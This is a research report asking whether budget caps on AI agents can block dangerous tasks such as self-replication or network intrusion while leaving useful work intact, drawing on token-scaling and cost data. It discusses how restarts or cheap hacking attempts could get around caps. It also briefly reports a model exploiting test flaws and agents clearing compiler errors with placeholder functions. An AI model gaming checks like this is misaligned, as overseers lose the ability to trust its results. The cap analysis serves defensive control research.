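# Whether dangerous AI agent tasks need disproportionately larger budgets than useful ones

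## The claim that dangerous tasks need bigger budgets, and how to test it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, with little or no human help. Each step uses computing power, so people who run agents often set a budget cap, a limit at which the agent stops even if it hasn't finished. Caps mostly exist to save money and end runs that have got stuck, but they might also offer some protection against dangerous behaviour. If an agent needs far more computing power to copy itself to other machines, amass money and servers, or keep its access to a company's network than it needs for ordinary work, a moderate cap would stop the dangerous activity and leave useful work almost untouched. If the dangerous activity needs little computing power, the same cap would either interfere with useful work or fail to stop the dangerous activity.

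### Agents, tokens and budgets

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a cap.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers charge for their models by the token. An agent's budget is the most it may use on a task, measured in tokens, money, running time or number of actions. Inspect, a widely used model-testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can cap all of these. According to *Setting Limits*, part of Inspect's documentation, a run that hits a cap ends early and nearly always scores as incorrect. In the results, an agent that ran out of budget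 therefore looks much like one that could not do the task.

The four units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. To compare tests whose designers had set limits in different units, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted the tokens their own agents had used by the time each published limit would have applied. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, 50 turns (a turn is one response from the model, typically an action) came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns therefore used about 34 times as many tokens. One reason is that a model rereads the conversation so far on every turn, and the total includes that reading, so late turns use more tokens than early ones. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a computer's command line, token use grew more slowly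 than time. A limit of 3.3 hours is twenty times as long as one of 10 minutes, but the agents used only about eight times as many tokens.

Prices widen the gap further. The sample prices in AISI's documentation include one model at $0.10 per million input tokens and another at $2.00, so a $2 cap buys 20 million input tokens with the first and one million with the second. Comparing the budgets of a dangerous task and a useful one means little unless both are in the same unit and, ideally, come from the same model.

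### Bounded tasks and bounded resources

The hope that limited resources might make AI safer predates today's agents. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, contrasted two designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. One carries out short-term goals that its users pick. The other, a "Sovereign", plans for the long term and directs its own open-ended operations. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on the subject, defines the first kind as an AGI whose orders can each be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Such a system does not need to be as powerful as possible, so its builders could in principle limit its power to what the task requires.

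Setting a bounded goal is harder than it looks. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", whose goal is to have a cauldron at least 90% full before 1pm. The goal is limited to one cauldron, has a deadline and can be fully achieved. But a broomstick that maximises the probability of success can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring with as much effort as it can exert. The article's solution is to let the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success and then stop. A budget cap instead limits the broomstick from outside, because the water runs out regardless of what the broomstick calculates.

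The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion from economics. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a task, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. Competitive services have to deliver "in bounded times and with bounded resources", and pressure to cut costs tends to remove whatever a task does not require. Drexler held that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration. Acquiring resources and preserving oneself mainly help with goals of indefinite scope, so a system that only has to translate a sentence would waste effort by collecting servers.

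This argument links danger to large budgets, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on a cap, but it concerns what a system has reason to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. A person can also order a system to break into one named network, which is a bounded task. Drexler acknowledged that bad actors could use strongly optimised AI for bad ends, and he counted theft and fraud among the ways AI systems can acquire resources. The case for budget caps depends on how much computing a dangerous act would take, which neither writer estimated.

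### Measuring the length of a task

Dangerous tasks might need bigger budgets because they might be longer. AISI observes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the budget a task needs grows with the task's length, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI warns that testers may therefore underrate a model by stopping it too soon. For the same reason, a budget cap would offer protection if dangerous tasks were reliably longer than useful ones.

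The usual measure of a task's length is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They drew on more than 800 timed attempts by people with relevant skills, totalling 2,529 hours. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and a task that involves speeding up a trading simulation has a length of eight hours. For tasks with human timings, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

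Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and the researchers fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each agent has two fitted numbers, h and the steepness β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly one hour. Because h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement, as one of the paper's main authors pointed out in a later note for METR (2026).

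A time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent runs. METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent might finish a task that takes a person eight hours in an hour or two, so a two-hour cap on running time would not confine it to two-hour tasks.

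A task can also be expensive without being long. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents could divide them up. When METR calls a task long, it means one like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next fault.

There are other reasons not to infer a task's budget directly from the time it takes a human. A horizon depends on the budget the testers allow. AISI, for example, measured its 80% horizon for cybersecurity tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software tasks, according to the note for METR. The figures for the longest tasks are especially uncertain. When METR enlarged its collection in 2026, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the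 rest. It now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

### The claim in exact terms

The claim can be stated in terms of B(task, p), the smallest budget at which an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. McFadyen and colleagues' method gives a way to find this budget. For each run, they record how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. A capability curve then plots the share of runs that have succeeded against the number of tokens used, and B(task, p) is the number of tokens at which the curve first reaches p.

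Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 4 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth fails. At p = 50%, B is 4 million tokens, because the third success brings the share of successful attempts to 60%. At p = 80%, B is 9 million. At p = 90%, the test gives no value for B, because it doesn't show whether a larger budget would have let the fifth attempt succeed. Failed attempts can leave B unknown on real tasks too. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the limit of what GPT-5 could do, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

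Now let C be the budget cap. C is a cheap safeguard only if most useful work has B below C and threat-relevant tasks have B above it. A threat-relevant task is one whose success would give an agent or its user dangerous power, such as self-replication, resource acquisition or a sustained intrusion. The budget ratio puts both conditions into one number:

budget ratio = (smallest budget at which a threat-relevant task succeeds) ÷ (budget that covers a stated share of useful work)

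The numerator is the budget of the dangerous task that needs the least, because a cap that blocks nine methods of self-replication but allows a tenth still allows self-replication. When the ratio is above one, a cap can fall between the two budgets.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether dangerous tasks need bigger budgets. An agent has three useful tasks and one dangerous one, and the two cases differ only in the budget the dangerous task needs.

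| Task | Tokens needed, case A | Tokens needed, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a small bug | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Draft a market report | 1 million | 1 million |
| Rewrite a program in another language | 4 million | 4 million |
| Copy itself to an outside server and keep running | 40 million | 2 million |
| Budget ratio, covering all useful work | 10 | 0.5 |

In case A, a cap of 10 million tokens is well above what any useful job needs, and it stops the copying at a quarter of the tokens it needs. In case B, no cap can allow every useful job and still stop the copying. A cap of 4 million allows both the rewrite and the copying, and a cap of 1.5 million blocks both. If the rewrite is what the customer is mainly paying for, losing that one job in three may mean losing most of the value. The result also depends on the stated share of useful jobs. If only the two cheapest are counted,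 the ratio in case B rises to 2, and the cap looks good again because the expensive job is left out.

The choice of p can change the result just as much. Someone who relies on an agent for useful work wants it to succeed most of the time, so the denominator should use a high p. An attacker may need only one success, so the numerator should use a low p, at least where failed attempts carry no penalty. An agent that succeeds within the cap one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. In the example of the five attempts, B for the same agent and task is 1 million tokens at p = 20% and 9 million at p = 80%. Using 80% in both the numerator and the denominator will make the cap look more protective than it is.

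If dangerous tasks need far larger budgets than useful ones, say ten or a hundred times larger, a cap can stop them with little loss of useful work, and nobody has to place it precisely. If the two need about the same budget, any cap gives up some useful work for some protection, and misjudging either budget by a factor of two could make the cap too high to stop dangerous tasks or too low for useful ones. The cap might still be useful as a trigger for human review, with the agent pausing until someone approves more spending. If dangerous tasks need smaller budgets than useful ones, a cap low enough to stop them also blocks much of the useful work, so protection has to come from other measures, such as controlling what the agent can reach or monitoring what it does.

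Deciding between these answers requires measuring B for both dangerous and useful tasks, and those measurements are hard to get from published tests. A success shows that the budget was enough for that run, though a better scaffold might have reduced the budget needed. A failure at the cap shows only that this agent, with this scaffold, needed a larger budget, if it could do the task at all. Published sources often don't report the cap. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on how testers had run seven well-known benchmarks and found that 42 didn't state a token limit and 57 didn't state a cost limit.

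## How an agent's compute needs grow with the length of a task

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested the effect of larger budgets by letting agents run far past the usual limits on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, academic knowledge and hacking. They allowed 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. Agents could try again after submitting an answer, and in some runs they were first told whether it was right. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the agent wrote a summary to replace the older part.

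### What a larger budget buys

On the five benchmarks outside hacking, the researchers compared success at the usual published budget with success at their own larger budget. They averaged the results over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (upper end), tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
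| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models. The software figures are steadier, and they suggest that a cap of 16 million tokens would barely reduce performance on tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro. A cap of 1 million would reduce it far more. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this work and related results, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

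On hacking tasks, by contrast, success was still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models that AISI tested. AISI used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, short exercises in which the agent has to break into something and find a hidden piece of text. Agents solved around 8% of these tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

A cap of 10 million tokens would put only that 8% out of reach, although the curves seem to favour a cap because performance on software tasks levels off at budgets where hacking is still improving. The shape of a capability curve also depends on how many hard tasks the benchmark contains, and the hacking curve may keep rising simply because its benchmark has more long tasks.

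The hacking curve also has no obvious point at which to place a cap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security-testing company Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Halving a cap would therefore lower the success rate by about the same number of points wherever the cap was set. The attempts were also cheap, averaging about $10 and always costing less than $60 with a limit of 50 million tokens.

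Irregular proposed judging such attempts by their cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At small budgets, this cost is high because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker trying to minimize this cost would therefore stop hopeless attempts early, which has much the same effect as a budget cap.

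Agents have much longer measured time horizons when they are given more tokens. For the best models on its hacking tasks, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Across models from the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Tests with a fixed token cap therefore underestimate the full ability of newer models more than that of older ones.

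### One long attempt or several short ones

A cap on each run's compute doesn't limit the total if the user can restart the agent. Whether restarting helps depends on how parallel compute, which is split across separate attempts, compares with serial compute, which goes into one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing a fixed total budget among up to ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

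On Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents answered questions without tools, ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, where agents work in an environment that keeps its state between steps, the gain was only 3 to 6 points and appeared only at large budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget reached somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens, or 2 to 3 million per attempt. With smaller budgets, too many attempts ran out of tokens before making useful progress.

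Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), traced this to individual tasks. An agent's successful runs at a given task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, at least on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a task usually takes about 10 million tokens and hardly ever less than 5 million. Twenty attempts of 1 million tokens each would almost certainly all fail, although together they use twice as many tokens as one success usually takes. A cap on tokens per run can therefore keep an agent from completing a long task even if it can restart any number of times, provided each attempt has to start from scratch.

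Long attempts eventually lose their advantage, though. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined problems that have no final answer, only better and worse solutions. After an agent had summarised its conversation a few times, it progressed no faster than it would have by repeatedly starting afresh. On one shape-packing puzzle, with 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones, so a cap of about 33 million tokens per session would not have worsened that agent's result.

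### Tokens against human time

The most direct evidence on length comes from AISI, which plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task against the time the task takes a skilled person. The chart covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens = k · t^α

Here t is human time, k is a constant, and AISI puts the exponent α at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An exponent of 1 means tokens grow in proportion to time. A task ten times longer would need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens (10^0.7 to 10^1.0). Because the pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that it reflects the work a task requires and not just waste.

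The footnote that gives the exponent also gives rounded figures that don't match it. These are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, growth in proportion to time would put an hour-long task at only 300,000. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so for token use to rise a millionfold, from thousands to billions, the exponent has to be about 1.8. Even with figures chosen to keep the exponent low, 9,000 tokens for the minute and exactly 1 billion for the week, it is about 1.5.

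One possible explanation is that the published exponent describes human time as a power of tokens, rather than the reverse. In that case, tokens would grow as time to the power 1.0 to 1.4, and a task ten times longer would need 10 to 27 times as many tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) contains a fit of this kind, in which the time horizon grows as the number of reasoning tokens to the power 0.85, so a horizon ten times longer goes with about 15 times as many tokens. However, that result concerns the reasoning that models do before answering a question, not agents working with tools.

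AISI says that compute scales "in proportion to" human time, which is consistent with an exponent close to 1 but doesn't show whether it is above or below 1. McFadyen and colleagues don't fit tokens against human time in their main text, and AISI lists the analysis behind the exponent as forthcoming.

In AISI's figures, a budget 20 times larger lengthened the 80% horizon sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours. By this estimate, the budget needed grows as task length raised to a power of about 1.5.

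| Basis of the estimate | Exponent of tokens on human time | Tokens for a task ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's exponent, tokens as a power of time | 0.7 to 1.0 | 5 to 10 times |
| AISI's exponent, time as a power of tokens | 1.0 to 1.4 | 10 to 27 times |
| Reasoning tokens in *Think Fast* | 1.2 | 15 times |
| AISI's 80% horizon at two budgets | 1.5 | 35 times |
| AISI's rounded figures | 1.8 | 60 times |

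Part of this spread arises because the successful run that used the least compute shows what an agent needs when everything goes well, while the 80% horizon shows what it needs to succeed reliably. In the budget ratio, the first measure suits dangerous tasks and the second suits useful ones.

Another reason an agent's compute needs grow faster than the time a human would need is that each turn can use more tokens than the last. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation that the model rereads in full. Six turns use about 42,000 tokens and 60 turns use about 3.7 million, which is 87 times as many. If the agent starts replacing old turns with summaries when the conversation reaches 130,000 tokens, the number of tokens used per turn stops rising, and 600 turns use about 40 million tokens, only 11 times as many as 60.

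Using only the successful run that took the least compute may also distort the slope in both directions. Agents solve short tasks often, and the lowest-compute run among many successes may have used unusually little, which makes the growth look steeper than it is. The chart also omits long tasks that no agent solved within its limit, which makes the growth look flatter.

A cap would limit hacking more than software work if hacking took more tokens for tasks of the same length. AISI does not report whether it does. Comparing the heights of the two sets of points on the chart would not settle this, because the sets come from different models. The hacking points come from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and the software points come from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, so a gap could reflect the models rather than the work. Small differences in slope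 would also produce larger gaps on longer tasks. If tokens grew with task length to the power of 0.7 for one kind of work and 1.0 for the other, and both took the same number of tokens at one hour, they would differ threefold at 40 hours.

In two of AISI's larger examples, the useful task used more tokens per hour of human work than the hacking task. No model completed The Last Ones, a hacking task on a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. If "weeks" means 120 working hours, that is about 8 million tokens per human hour. The comparison is rough because both the models and the tasks differ.

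### What an hour of human work costs an agent

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the hourly cost of AI agents, counting the hours a person would need for the same work. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon lengthens with spending, and divided the cost by the horizon. METR's human engineers cost about $120 per hour on this measure.

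Every model has a point on its curve where an hour of work is cheapest, which Ord calls its sweet spot. The lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Further along, the curve flattens, and spending more adds little to the length of task the model can complete. Ord placed the saturation point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. Grok 4 cost $13 per hour at that point, while o3 cost $350 per hour, well above the human rate, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

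GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much, which is far steeper growth than in any row of the table above.

Ord cautioned against relying too heavily on the data. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and its estimates may be several times too high, although such an error would not change the ratio between GPT-5's two figures. Some models submitted their answers only at the end, so their curves look flat even while they were making progress. The chart also covers few models, the definition of saturation is partly arbitrary, and Ord read the trends off the chart rather than calculating them.

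The cost per task can rise without agents becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of the rise. Agents now take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and agents may also use more compute relative to what a person would cost on the same task. Ord's hourly figures measure the second cause separately from the first.

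In a comment on that essay, Ord added that the curves are steep at low budgets, with the horizon growing, by eye, as something like the fifth power of compute. In that range, a task ten times longer needs only about 1.6 times the compute. A task's length therefore has little effect on the compute it needs while the task is easy for a model, but a large effect near the limit of what the model can do. A compute cap would best separate a dangerous task from useful ones when the dangerous task is near that limit, and would work less well once the task is easy for a better model.

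The gains from human spending do not level off in the same way. In July 2026, METR used this idea to propose the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent gives better value below that amount and the human above it. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind past entries suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500.

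METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress that held up when measured again. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If 1% progress costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

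A cap on tokens alone would also have left most of the spending in this test uncontrolled. In most runs, between 70% and 90% of the money went on experiments, which the agents ran on as many as 32 GPUs, rather than on the models' tokens. METR attributes part of the cost to its own setup, because agents with constant access to the GPUs ran many wasteful experiments.

### Falling prices and longer horizons

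A cap that blocks a task today may allow it later, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. METR, in a review of ways to measure agents, quotes a finding by Gundlach and colleagues (2026) that a fixed capability becomes dramatically cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. The cost can fall sharply from one version to the next. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens. If so, fixed token caps would become less restrictive over time, as dollar caps would.

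If the compute needed for dangerous and useful tasks fell at the same rate, the ratio between their budgets would stay the same and an operator could lower the cap to match. In four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured token use, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. The decline was largest for hacking and much smaller for the two software benchmarks. This is some evidence that the ratio is shrinking, although the comparison is imperfect because the hacking results come from a partly different set of models.

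Newer models, however, improved mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, more than by becoming more efficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a similar pattern, in which capability curves move upwards over time and the largest useful token budget grows, but the gain per token shows no steady trend.

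METR's time horizons show how quickly AI agents have become able to complete longer tasks. On the task collection it introduced in January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR warns that estimates from about that length upward are unreliable because the collection contains too few tasks that the best models fail.

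Cheating also complicated METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on its standard scaffold, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. METR published its next round of results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated chart includes tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

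Agents succeed less often on real work than these horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

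## What useful agent work costs

The downside of a budget cap depends on how much useful work needs more than the cap allows. Most requests take an agent seconds or minutes, but the largest projects have used more than $100,000 worth of tokens.

### Ordinary sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best public data on how long agents run. Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. After mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled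 and people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

These times understate the size of the tasks. A session can contain many stretches of work, separated by the user's replies. Even a short stretch can use a lot of tokens, because Claude Code can start other agents that work in parallel. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

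*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses token use in GitHub Copilot, a rival coding agent. Its sample from June 2026 has 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, an average of about 59 calls and 7.3 million tokens per session. The median is probably much lower, because a few very long sessions can raise the average a lot.

The average call used about 125,000 tokens, which suggests that the total includes all the text the model reread on each call. Rereading is cheaper than reading new text. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that the provider can cache the model's work on the start of a prompt and reuse it for the next request. Two sessions with the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts.

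In June, GitHub began charging Copilot users by the token. *The Agentic Bill Comes Due* estimates that a modelled task with heavy agent use, with 250,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, costs $1.85 with GPT-5.5 and $0.28 with a cheaper model. Some users complained of much higher charges, including more than $6 for one request and $11.80 for a session that left the problem unsolved. People are more likely to post about a shocking bill, so these amounts are probably above average.

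The modelled task uses only 270,000 tokens, far fewer than the average Copilot session. Two of the large projects described below averaged about $0.35 and $2.10 per million tokens, including cached tokens. At those rates, an average Copilot session would cost about $2.50 to $15. *The Token Meter Is Moving Pricing Power To Whichever Model Is Cheapest* puts the bills of Uber's heaviest users at $500 to $2,000 a month each, or roughly $25 to $95 per working day.

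All these figures are for coding, and much less is known about other work. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Because Anthropic counted individual actions, work with many small steps, such as repeatedly editing files, has a larger share than it would in a count of tasks. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* covers a wider range of activity by examining 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents can now send emails, browse the web, run code and make payments. But an agent might use a tool for a second or for days, so the number of tools is weak evidence of the budgets that work outside software needs.

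### The most expensive projects

In 2026, GitHub rewrote the software that runs Copilot's sessions, tools and model calls. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $120,000 in tokens over 14.5 weeks, or about $8,300 a week. Agents wrote most of the code under the direction of one engineer, Stephen Toub, while teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

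Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, was faster and more automated. Claude agents, up to 64 at a time, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then, for each of the 1,448 files, one agent translated the file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. Similar loops fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner monitored the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong, such as when they were getting rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders.

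Before Sumner merged the new code, the work had used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Prices of $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens, respectively, would give almost exactly that total. At those prices, cached input would account for less than half of the cost, although it made up 92% of the tokens.

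Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 working hours each, that comes to about 13 million tokens and $27.50 for each hour of human work. The cost is well below the $120 an hour Ord used for METR's human engineers.

Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* describes an even larger project, in which the developer Maurice Heumann spent three months reconstructing the source code of a 2009 shooter game with as many as 17 agents at once. Heumann estimated that he used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at per-token prices but cost about €1,200 through flat-rate subscriptions. A $10,000 cap would have stopped the project early at per-token prices but would never have taken effect with the subscriptions.

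The first month's code was easy to read but wrong, and a reviewing agent had let the mistakes through because it had no objective standard to check against. The project then switched to an automatic test that compared each rebuilt function with the original game. Trying to salvage the early code took longer than starting again would have.

The tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, are much smaller than those projects. One model used a billion tokens on a program, which would cost about $350 at the average price per token in Heumann's project, or about $2,100 at the average price in the Bun rewrite. Engineers corrected the agents in those two projects, but nobody does so during a benchmark attempt.

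CNN reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had run about 950 agents for 21 hours to search DNA databases, and that they had found a new enzyme system. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 17,000 for Bun. At Bun's rate of roughly $10 per agent-hour, the search would have cost about $200,000, though searching databases may well take fewer tokens than writing code. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

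### Runs and projects

These totals cover whole projects, but a cap may apply to each run, meaning one agent's continuous work on one assignment. A project can contain thousands of runs. The table divides each total among the smallest units for which figures are available.

| Work | Total | Pieces | Average per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot rewrite | $120,000 | 128 pull requests | $940 |
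| Bun rewrite | $165,000, or 79 billion tokens | 6,502 commits | $25, or 12 million tokens |
| Enzyme search | 20,000 agent-hours | 950 agents | 21 hours |
| One MirrorCode program | Up to 1 billion tokens | One attempt | Up to 1 billion tokens |

A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a set of changes submitted for review. Neither is exactly a run, since an agent can make several commits, and in the Bun rewrite several agents contributed to each file. The averages also don't show how large the largest runs were. Even so, the MirrorCode attempt used about 80 times as many tokens as the average Bun commit, and the whole Bun rewrite used about 80 times as many as the MirrorCode attempt. A cap of 100 million tokens per run would have ended the MirrorCode attempt a tenth of the way through but might have had little effect on the Bun rewrite. A cap of 10 billion tokens on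 the whole job would have stopped the Bun rewrite but not the MirrorCode attempt.

Bun's agents could work in short runs because finished code stayed in shared files, so when one agent stopped, another could continue from its saved work. The failed attempts described in the previous section each had to start from scratch, which is why splitting a long task among them worked so badly. Dividing a project into short runs depends on finding parts that one agent can finish and others can build on.

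Some projects still use very long runs. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) describes a web browser that agents built over a few weeks for Cursor, a company that sells coding tools. The longest continuous run lasted about a week. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN with some faults, but an engineer who maintains a rival web engine called its code "a tangle of spaghetti".

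Short runs don't necessarily mean frequent human checks. GitHub's engineers reviewed the work while the company kept releasing new versions of the software, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). In the Bun rewrite, other agents and automatic tests did most of the checking, and the agents made as many as 695 commits in an hour, far more than one person could read. People can also be much more involved. The developer of the Ladybird browser described using agents to translate its JavaScript engine as "human-directed, not autonomous code generation" (quoted in Willison, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, 2026).

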